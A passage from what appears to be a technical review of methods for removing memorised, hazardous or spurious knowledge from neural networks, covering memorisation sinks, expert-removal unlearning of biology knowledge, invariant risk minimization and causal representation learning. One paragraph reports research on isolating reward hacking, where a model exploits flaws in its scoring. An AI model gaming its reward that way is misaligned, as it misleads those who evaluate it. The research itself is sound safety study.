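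Ghosal and colleagues propose a different way to separate the two kinds of learning. In their main experiment, every document used 70% of the units in the chosen layers, and the other 30% formed a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each document's identification number selected 30% of the pool, so the same sinks were active every time that document appeared. Training on the document updated both the shared units and its active sinks. The researchers removed the whole pool after training.

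The method relies on different documents reinforcing general patterns but interfering with each other's exact wording. An ordinary network partly forgets a document's wording between repetitions and then learns it again, which spreads the memorised text through the network. A sink is active for fewer documents than the shared units, so it is subject to less interference and retains the wording. When the document next appears, the sink already predicts much of it, so the shared units have less left to memorise. Different sinks are active for different documents, so the shared units also cannot come to depend on any particular sink.

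In the small experiment, the model without its sinks was about as good on new stories as an ordinary model. Removing the sinks raised its loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, without making the models worse on new ones.

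The removal was thus incomplete, and the researchers did not test whether someone could still extract the memorised text. The method also depends on recognising each repetition of a document. It still worked when the identification number changed 10% of the time, but worked poorly at 50%. Nobody has to judge which documents are harmful.

Shilov and colleagues tested a variant similar to this approach on Wikipedia. It preserved more general ability than full masking but achieved a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology. The variant let biology articles update more weights, so the experiment tests sharing weights rather than giving each document its own sinks.

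### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

All these methods act while a network is first learning a subject. According to the research agenda, later training offers less opportunity because the network has largely settled on its internal structure. Jin, Ma and colleagues address this problem in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three models they tested, has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

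Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. For every existing expert $i$, it calculates

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

the difference between how often the router selects that expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text. If it selects one expert for 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of ordinary tokens, $\Delta_i$ is 0.07. An expert that it selects for 12% of both has a $\Delta_i$ of zero, because it is busy but not specialised. REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals.

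In the next stage, hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones, while the router learns from both. The new experts are unavailable for ordinary text, so the old ones learn to process it without them. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens, but not ordinary ones, to the new experts. Shared components such as attention stay fixed. The developers then delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

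The next table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. "Later" means after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. REX's new experts stay in place during this training and are removed afterwards.

| Model | Original | REX | REX, later | RMU alone | RMU alone, later |
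|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

RMU alone is sometimes as good at first, but most of the knowledge returns with further training. Less returns with REX, although the rise of 25 percentage points on Intern-S2 shows that a good deal still can.

Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they held most of the knowledge it needed for the test. Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 before the RMU step lowered its score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so much of the knowledge was elsewhere in the model and the cleanup had to suppress it. The new experts still mattered, because deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts only lowered the score to 78.9%.

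General ability declined too. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline across the three models. Related capabilities often rely on the same internal features, which the agenda calls entanglement. When they do, removing one capability is likely to damage the other.

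### What this means for spurious features

Most of these experiments target a subject or a capability, and an article or a token can belong mainly to one subject. A spurious feature, however, usually appears in the same example as the core feature. For example, every Waterbirds image contains both a bird and a background, and the network computes one loss for the whole image. If an engineer routed images of waterbirds on water to a removable block, the block would learn about both the birds and the water.

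Pictures of empty lakes and forests would avoid this problem, because they could teach the block about backgrounds alone. The block might then also absorb what the network learns about backgrounds from the bird pictures. But if the block also helps predict the label, it will act like a companion network, and the rest of the network will learn about birds mostly from the 240 bias-conflicting images.

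Preventing co-adaptation would also be harder. Shilov and colleagues set the removable weights to zero for examples that do not contain the unwanted subject, but every bird photograph has some background. If these weights were set to zero for bird photographs, the other units would have to learn the background, which would defeat absorption. Cutting out the birds and placing them on a blank background would solve this, but that would be correcting the dataset. For tasks with a separate loss for each pixel, the agenda suggests dividing an image into meaningful regions and routing each region's loss. That requires knowing where the spurious feature is, and it works only if the core feature is in a different region.

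The removable part would probably need to span several layers. In a small vision transformer that Tsoy and Konstantinov divided into six blocks, four blocks each accounted for 25% to 49% of the encoding of a spurious feature. No single block accounted for more than 1% of the loss of the core feature. Deleting the spurious feature might therefore not restore the core feature, because the network may never have learned to carry it through to the output.

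Gradient routing also needs someone to label at least some examples of what it should isolate, in line with the impossibility proof by Lin and colleagues. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replace these labels with a direction in a model's internal activations. It aimed to isolate reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of solving the task. Measured hacking was 0.323 without routing and fell to zero with a direction meant to distinguish hacking from honest solutions. But it also fell to zero with a direction that distinguished vampires from werewolves, and to 0.094 with a random direction. The direction's meaning evidently did not explain the reduction, and according to the post's title, the approach does not work in realistic settings.

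These methods therefore avoid the need to delete data, but they still require knowledge about it. They are useful when labels are incomplete, or when an example contains too much valuable information to discard. Memorisation sinks require the least judgement, because they can assign units using only a document's identity. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning units by data source instead. With X-rays, for example, each hospital could have its own removable units, which might learn cues that help only at that hospital. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for spurious features, and the shared units could still learn a misleading cue that appears at every hospital.

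## Keeping only features whose link to the label is stable across environments

Ghosal and colleagues suggested using a hospital's identity to decide where a network stores what it learns. It can also help decide which features the network should use at all. If a mark on an X-ray predicts pneumonia far better at one hospital than at another, it probably won't be reliable at a third. Some researchers therefore look for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment. This is the main attempt to make networks learn only causal features, although a stable feature isn't necessarily a cause.

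### Testing every set of variables

The idea began in statistics, with data whose variables someone has already listed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that a label keeps the same relationship to its full set of direct causes as long as nobody intervenes on the label itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, goes through every subset $S$ of the variables, fits a linear regression of the label on that subset, and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. It rejects the subsets that fail and keeps only the variables that appear in all the others:

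$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

If {A, B} and {A, C} are the only subsets to pass, the method identifies A as a cause and leaves B and C undecided. When each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a stable subset, the method has at least a 95% chance of identifying no false causes, because its output contains only true causes whenever the full set of true causes passes. With only one environment, the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues.

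Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They could check eight of the causal links it predicted against deletions held out from the analysis, and six were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9.2% of the time, and rival methods got one or two of eight right. When they relaxed the requirement on model fit, nine of 21 predictions were correct.

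The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 30 variables give more than a billion. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested subsets of at most three. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach but replaces the search with sampling. It trains a generative model to propose plausible subsets and favours those whose loss is low on average and varies little between environments. Using a soft score instead of the invariance test makes larger problems feasible but gives up the guarantee against false causes.

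The original test can also be too strict. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best regression coefficients are:

| Inputs used to predict $Y$ | Variance of 10 | Variance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
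| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has a stable coefficient. Invariant causal prediction would still reject $X_1$, because the errors vary twice as much in the second environment.

### One classifier for every environment

Testing subsets makes little sense for images, where no single pixel is a meaningful feature. Arjovsky and colleagues instead let the network learn its own features. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), divides a network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

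$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires $w$ to be the best of all possible classifiers $v$ in every environment. If the representation contains a feature whose link to the label varies, the best classifier will differ between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows, 80% of which show green pastures in one country and 90% in another. In the coloured digits example, colour likewise predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-only classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be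 75% confident in both environments.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network as the representation and multiplies its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

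If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss. For a classifier that outputs $+a$ or $-a$ depending on the colour, the derivative under logistic loss is $a(\sigma(a) - q)$, where $\sigma(a)$ is the classifier's confidence and $q$ is how often the colour predicts the label correctly. Fitting this classifier to the pooled data gives 85% confidence and $a = 1.73$. The derivative is then $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) = 0.087$ in environment 1 and $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.90) = -0.087$ in environment 2.

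| Classifier | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.015 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

Without the penalty, colour has the lower total loss, 0.845 compared with 1.125. The penalty on colour is so small that $\lambda$ must exceed about 19 for shape to have the lower total. On the full coloured-digit task, Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% test accuracy, close to what Lin and colleagues later measured for IRM.

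### How many environments the method needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models and sufficiently varied environments, stability across the training environments implies stability across all environments. The theorem requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With 100 inputs and 10 features, it requires about 100 environments. They note that two are often enough in practice. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

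Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that in linear classification, IRM recovers the ideal classifier when there are more environments than spurious dimensions in the data. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features.

An invented example with two spurious features, A and B, shows why. The table gives each feature's average value when the label is positive. The average for negative labels has the opposite sign, and the noise is the same throughout.

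| Environment | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training hospital 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New hospital | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Neither A nor B has a stable link to the label in training, but their sum does, so a linear network can use the sum without breaking the constraint. At the new hospital, the sum predicts the wrong label. Training on all three hospitals would rule out every such combination. When colour is the only spurious feature, two environments are enough, which helps explain why IRM succeeds on coloured digits. Photographs may contain thousands of spurious dimensions, and few datasets include the thousands of environments that might be needed to rule them out.

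Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in the nonlinear case, there is a network that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training data. But because the penalty constrains the network only where there are training data, in a sufficiently different environment it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained network on nearly all examples. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a network. Still, a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee that a network will work in a very different hospital, which is the case IRM was meant to solve.

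### Where the penalty departs from the ideal

Other objections apply to IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, rather than to the ideal objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss the invariant classifier even on simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

The coloured digits illustrate the gap if the shape matches the label 95% of the time instead of 75%. One possible classifier always predicts the label the shape indicates, but with 99.3% confidence when the colour agrees and 71.2% when it does not. The next table compares its confidence with its accuracy.

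| Shape and colour | Confidence | Correct, environment 1 | Correct, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Disagree | 71.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% |

In environment 1, the classifier is slightly too confident when the two features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. In environment 2, both errors are reversed. Within each environment, the two errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero to within rounding. The ideal objective would reject this classifier, since the same output corresponds to different label probabilities in the two environments. Under IRMv1, this classifier scores better than the shape-only classifier at any $\lambda$, because its average loss is 0.144 instead of 0.199. If colour later matches the label only 10% of the time, its loss rises to 0.522 because its confidence is wrong, although its accuracy stays at 95%. *The Missing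 Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the problem to restricting $w$ to linear functions, which turns a condition on every output value into a condition on an average.

IRM also works less well with large networks, according to Lin and colleagues, who note that earlier research attributes this to overfitting. An example with margin $m$ contributes $m/(1+e^m)$ to the size of the derivative, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 but only 0.0005 at a margin of 10. A network that memorises its training set with large margins therefore has almost no penalty in any environment, whichever features it uses. Researchers have tried to limit the overfitting by using sparser networks and by reweighting examples. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports that when each environment has too little data, the penalty can be close to zero even though the predictions are not invariant.

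Some methods instead penalise differences in loss between environments. But a classifier that uses only core features can still have a higher loss at a hospital with harder cases. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows that penalising unequal losses can then steer training away from the invariant classifier, and reweights the examples to make the losses comparable. The same objection applies to the variance score of Malarkkan and colleagues.

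### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets that each span several environments, nine baseline algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. They found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results across the datasets. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since by definition no data from the new environment are available for tuning.

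*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties are part of the problem, because minimising the loss and a penalty together can leave the training loss higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy in both familiar and new environments. It proposes reducing the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss. This seems less suitable when the spurious feature is the most predictive one, as on the coloured digits, because avoiding that feature must raise the training loss.

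IRM can still outperform other methods by a wide margin when its environments are built around a known spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested IRM on recognising smiles, with environments based on gender, the spurious feature. Its worst-case accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 58.1% for group DRO and 47.6% for ordinary training. They also tested it on predicting house prices, training on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and testing on newer ones. With each decade as an environment, IRM's worst-case squared error was 0.682, slightly higher than the 0.670 for ordinary training. These results suggest that much of IRM's benefit depends on how well the environments isolate the spurious feature, and most real datasets have only the divisions their collectors recorded.

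Research on the method has continued regardless. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists five later papers that build on the IRMv1 penalty, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) recommends IRM for diagnostic models that fail at new hospitals. Neither the list nor the recommendation is evidence against the DomainBed result, which is still the standard a new penalty has to meet.

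### Working without environment labels

When nobody has recorded the environments, a program can try to infer them. EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, starts with an ordinary network and keeps it fixed. It gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the IRM penalty. A new network then trains with IRM or group DRO on the inferred environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL mostly separated birds on their usual backgrounds from birds on unusual ones, and worst-group accuracy rose by 18%.

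Inferred environments can be better than real ones. When EIIL splits the coloured digits by whether colour matches the label, the two groups differ far more than the original environments, where colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of examples.

But a program that is free to assign every example separately could put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. The label would then never vary within an environment, so no feature, not even the core feature, would have a stable link to it. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* identifies this split as one that maximises the objective in a simplified version of the method. Lin and colleagues prove that if such splits are allowed, an invariant learner is no longer guaranteed to keep the core features.

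Their own method, ZIN, avoids this by making the environments depend only on the auxiliary variable $Z$. A function $\rho$ assigns each example to one of $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$, or divides it among several. The full objective is

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \big].$$

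Here $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, $\omega_k$ is one trained for environment $k$ alone, and $R_k$ is that environment's share of the loss. If a specialised classifier achieves a lower loss than the shared one in its environment, the representation must contain an unstable feature. During training, $\rho$ is adjusted to widen these gaps in loss, while the representation is adjusted to narrow them.

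Lin and colleagues state their two conditions on $Z$ in terms of $H(Y \mid \cdot)$, the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach with the given information. For the core features $X_v$ and each spurious feature $X_s^k$, the conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

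On the coloured digits with shape 75% reliable, knowing the environment lowers the best loss of a colour classifier from 0.423 to 0.413 but doesn't lower that of a shape classifier. This reduction of 0.010 is small compared with the advantage of using colour. A classifier that uses both features has a loss of 0.354 and a penalty of 0.0085, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to exceed about 24 before shape alone, with a loss of 0.562, is better.

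If the first condition fails, ZIN discards some core features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. The proof also assumes that every feature adds information about the label and that the representation selects from a list of features or combines them linearly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable guarantee for general nonlinear networks.

They tested the method on artificial data in which a spurious feature became less reliable over time. The feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and either 70% or 90% of the time in the second. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

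| Method | Environment information | Falls to 70%, core feature 90% reliable | Falls to 90%, core feature 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 57.3% | 7.6% |
| EIIL | None | 16.8% | 59.4% |
| ZIN | Time | 85.4% | 64.7% |
| IRM | True environments | 85.5% | 65.3% |

ZIN nearly matched IRM in both cases. EIIL did well only when the spurious feature was more reliable overall, probably because its first network then relied mainly on that feature. On house prices, ZIN used the year of construction and reduced the worst-case error to 0.482, clearly lower than IRM's with fixed decades.

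Peters and colleagues had used a similar idea to study which pupils earn a degree. They split 4,739 pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was less than ten miles away. Of 8,192 subsets of variables, 1,565 passed the stability test, and they identified test scores and the father's lack of a degree as causes. The split is valid because earning a degree cannot affect how far away the college was beforehand. Splitting by a consequence of the label, such as later income, could make even true causes look unstable.

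### Features that are stable in only some environments

Requiring stability everywhere can discard useful causes. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which

$$y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_3 = y + \text{noise},$$

and $c$ is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the label, but IRM across all environments keeps only $x_1$, because the effect of $x_2$ changes sign. A word that is friendly in one online community and insulting in another behaves in the same way.

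Their method, P-IRM, first groups the environments that have the same value of $c$ and then applies IRM within each group. This lets it keep $x_2$ while still discarding $x_3$, which is only an effect of the label. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\varepsilon$ all have variance 1, keeping $x_2$ halves the expected squared error from 2 to 1. Predicting in a new environment requires knowing which group that environment belongs to.

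Grouping the environments is the difficult part because, without outside information, the computation needed to find a good grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments. Choraria and colleagues therefore assume that something, such as the date of a text or the community it came from, reveals which environments resemble a reference environment. Under this assumption, they prove a lower bound on the probability that P-IRM recovers the desired feature. For example, suppose there are 11 features, and the group consists of the reference environment and four others that differ from it in at most two feature weights. If every other unstable feature has more than three times as many possible weights as the desired one, the probability is at least 67%.

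Choraria and colleagues concede that ordinary training would probably beat both IRM and P-IRM in the simple setting of their theorem, because all the features in that setting are causal. The case for partial invariance is stronger when the data also contains spurious features like $x_3$ that need to be removed.

### When the label causes the appearance

IRM is designed to find features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. Both causes and effects of the label can meet this criterion, so IRM does not distinguish between them. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label produces the core features by a fixed process, so the features that IRM should keep are effects. Fokoué's theorem does not account for this distinction, since its proof treats any invariant feature as causal.

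The difference matters in medicine. If the label is a biopsy result, the shadow of a tumour on an X-ray is an effect of the label, just as a bird's appearance is an effect of its species. A method that kept only the direct causes of the disease might keep the patient's smoking history and discard the shadow, which the network is supposed to recognise. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in most tasks with human annotations, the image causes the label instead, because the annotator works from the image.

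In anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the input, a real sign of disease can fail IRM's test. Suppose a shadow appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, a patient with a shadow has a 90% chance of being sick. At a hospital where only 10% are sick, the chance is $0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50\%$. The disease produces the shadow in the same way at both hospitals, but the probability of the label given the shadow differs, so IRM would penalise a network for using it.

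Recent work on such tasks reverses the requirement. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment once the label is known:

$$\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y.$$

The shadow passes this test because it appears in 90% of sick patients at both hospitals. A hospital's metal token fails if it appears in sick patients' images at one hospital but not at the other. The method, ACIA, first learns a detailed representation that includes the effects of both the disease and the hospital. A second stage then extracts the part that passes the test. An extra loss term compares the average features of patients with the same label at different hospitals and penalises any difference.

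On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, ACIA reached 84.4% accuracy, while the best competing method in the paper's comparison reached 65.5%. Camelyon17 is a much more demanding test than the paper's coloured digits, on which ACIA scored 99%. That score would be impossible on the standard version of the digits, where a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so the paper's version must be easier. The loss term is weaker than the condition it stands for, because equal averages do not imply equal distributions. For example, a feature that is always 0 at one hospital and equally often $+1$ and $-1$ at another has the same average at both.

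The reversed requirement can also fail. Suppose radiologists everywhere label an X-ray positive if they see a nodule of any size, but one hospital's patients mostly have large nodules and another's mostly have small ones. Positive images then look different at the two hospitals, so the reversed test would reject nodule size as a feature, even though the labelling rule is the same. IRM's test would accept it. Engineers therefore need to know how the labels arose before choosing between the two tests.

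## Recovering causal variables and separate mechanisms from raw data

Invariant causal prediction can identify causes with a statistical guarantee, but it requires a list of variables, which images and text don't come with. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables that generated the data, such as the size of a bird and the brightness of the scene, and the causal links between them. Deciding which of these variables a classifier should use is a later step.

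### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the hidden variables

In the usual setting, an unknown mixing function $f$ turns hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ into the observed data, $x = f(z)$. For a photograph, $f$ covers everything from the arrangement of objects to the camera's response. Researchers observe only $x$ and train an encoder to output $z$.

The data cannot determine the order of the hidden variables or their units. One common standard therefore requires only that each output be a reversible rescaling of one hidden variable (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*). A weaker standard requires separate blocks of variables but allows mixing within each block. Two blocks could be enough to remove a shortcut if one held the core features and the other held the spurious ones.

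Even the weaker standard is out of reach without further assumptions. Suppose that the hidden variables behind a set of X-rays are the size of a nodule, $z_1$, and the brightness of the image, $z_2$. They are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped, gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

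These are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since $z$ can be calculated from $u$, there is a second mixing function that produces exactly the same X-rays from $u$. No number of unlabelled images can show which pair is the real one, but the two pairs behave very differently:

| Change in the image | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule larger by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
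| Image brighter by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

If a network stored $u_1$ and $u_2$, an engineer could not remove brightness by deleting one of them. The remaining number would still account for half the variance in brightness, and the deletion would also remove half the information about nodule size.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets have the same distribution, and in each of them every new variable depends on every old one. The example uses normal distributions for simplicity. With other distributions, one can convert each variable to a normal one, rotate the normal variables, and convert back.

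Lin and colleagues' theorem, that labelled examples cannot determine which of two known features is causal, assumes the features have already been identified. This theorem shows that unlabelled examples are not enough to identify them.

### A test with 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods have the right inductive biases for real images. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. Each method adds a penalty meant to make every number in the compressed image represent one factor, such as an object's position. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images with known factors.

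The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Researchers also had no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. When Locatello and colleagues chose settings on one dataset and used them on another, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. When they also changed the score used to measure separation, the figure fell to 54.9%. The scores add to the difficulty because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, found that they do not always identify the same representations as well separated.

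The experiment found that separated factors did not reliably help later classifiers learn from fewer examples, although researchers had expected them to. This part of the result is weaker than the rest because few of the models separated the factors well.

### Information that rules out the rotation

Extra information can make the hidden variables identifiable, and the X-ray example shows how each kind works.

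The variables' distributions can differ between environments. Suppose nodule size has a variance of 4 at a second hospital. Size and brightness are still independent there, but $u_1$ and $u_2$ now have a correlation of 0.6, so a method that requires independent variables at both hospitals would reject $u$. Curved mixing functions allow many more alternatives than rotations, so ruling them out requires more environments. One method, Sufficient Change, requires $2n + 1$ environments if $n$ hidden variables differ between them, or 21 for ten such variables.

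Paired observations show the same thing before and after a change. If a radiographer takes two X-rays of one patient at different exposures, only $z_2$ changes in the representation $z$, while both $u_1$ and $u_2$ change in $u$. A method that selects the representation with the fewest changing variables would select $z$.

Video can provide similar information if each variable depends on only a few others in the previous frame. Suppose $z_1$ keeps 90% of its value from one frame to the next and $z_2$ keeps 50%, each with some added noise. Then the next value of $u_1$ is $0.7u_1 + 0.2u_2$ plus noise, so the rotated variables influence each other while the original ones don't. A penalty on the number of links between variables would favour the original ones.

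Researchers can also restrict the mixing function, for example by assuming that each block of variables determines a separate part of the image. Like an inductive bias in a classifier, this restriction helps only if it matches how the data were generated.

### A theorem based on interventions

Interventions are the most direct source of information. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) proves that interventions can identify the hidden variables even when $f$ is as complicated as a deep network. The data consist of one ordinary dataset and several others, each collected after an intervention on one hidden variable. The result doesn't require knowing which variable each intervention changed, or having matching images from before and after.

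The guarantee rests on four assumptions, which real data meet to different degrees:

| Assumption | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The mixing function is smooth, and different hidden values always give different data | Fails when one object completely hides another |
| Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normal noise | A rough approximation for quantities such as size, but wrong for categories such as species |
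| Each intervention changes one variable and cuts it off from its causes | Plausible in some genetic and robotic experiments, but rare in collections of photographs |
| Every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention | Requires control over variables that nobody has listed yet |

Under these assumptions, the data determine the hidden variables and the causal diagram, up to the order and scale of the variables. Waterbirds violates the second assumption and the last two, because its main variables are categories and it contains no intervention datasets.

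A simple case shows why interventions help. Suppose an intervention raises the mean of $z_1$ from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1. Let $p_0$ be the probability density of the ordinary data and $p_1$ that of the data after the intervention. If $z_1$ has no causes among the other variables, then

$$\log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = z_1 - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The mixing function cancels out of the ratio because it is the same in both datasets. A classifier that distinguishes the two datasets as well as possible must calculate this ratio, so it must extract $z_1$ from the pixels.

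If a variable has causes, the ratio also shows how the variable depends on them. Suppose that $z_2 = a z_1 + \text{noise}$, and that an intervention replaces $z_2$ with an independent normal variable of mean 0 and variance 1, the same variance as the noise. The logarithm of the ratio is then $\frac{1}{2}(z_2 - a z_1)^2 - \frac{1}{2}z_2^2$. Buchholz and colleagues give the last layer of their network a similar form, so training it to recognise each intervention also estimates the causal weights.

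They tested the method on drawings of balls whose hidden variables were the balls' coordinates. They scored it with the usual measure, which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the strength of their correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten, whereas an ordinary variational autoencoder never scored above 0.31. The ten-ball test had 20 hidden variables and used a million images, half of them collected under interventions.

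The assumptions are hard to relax. With $d$ hidden variables, the full result needs at least $d$ interventions. If the interventions only weaken a variable's links to its causes instead of cutting them, we can recover from the data which variables are upstream of which, but not the variables themselves. If the interventions change only the noise of variables that have causes, every causal diagram fits the data.

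Other results relax one assumption but add another. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows each intervention to change several variables but requires a linear mixing function. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) covers hidden variables that are either on or off, such as whether a ball is visible. Its method exactly recovered the causal diagram of four hidden variables from 10,000 simulated pictures of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels.

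### Tests on a real optical system and on realistic simulations

Most researchers test a method on artificial data that meet its assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods on data from a real device instead. A light source shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these variables, so they could arrange exactly the causal links and interventions that each method requires.

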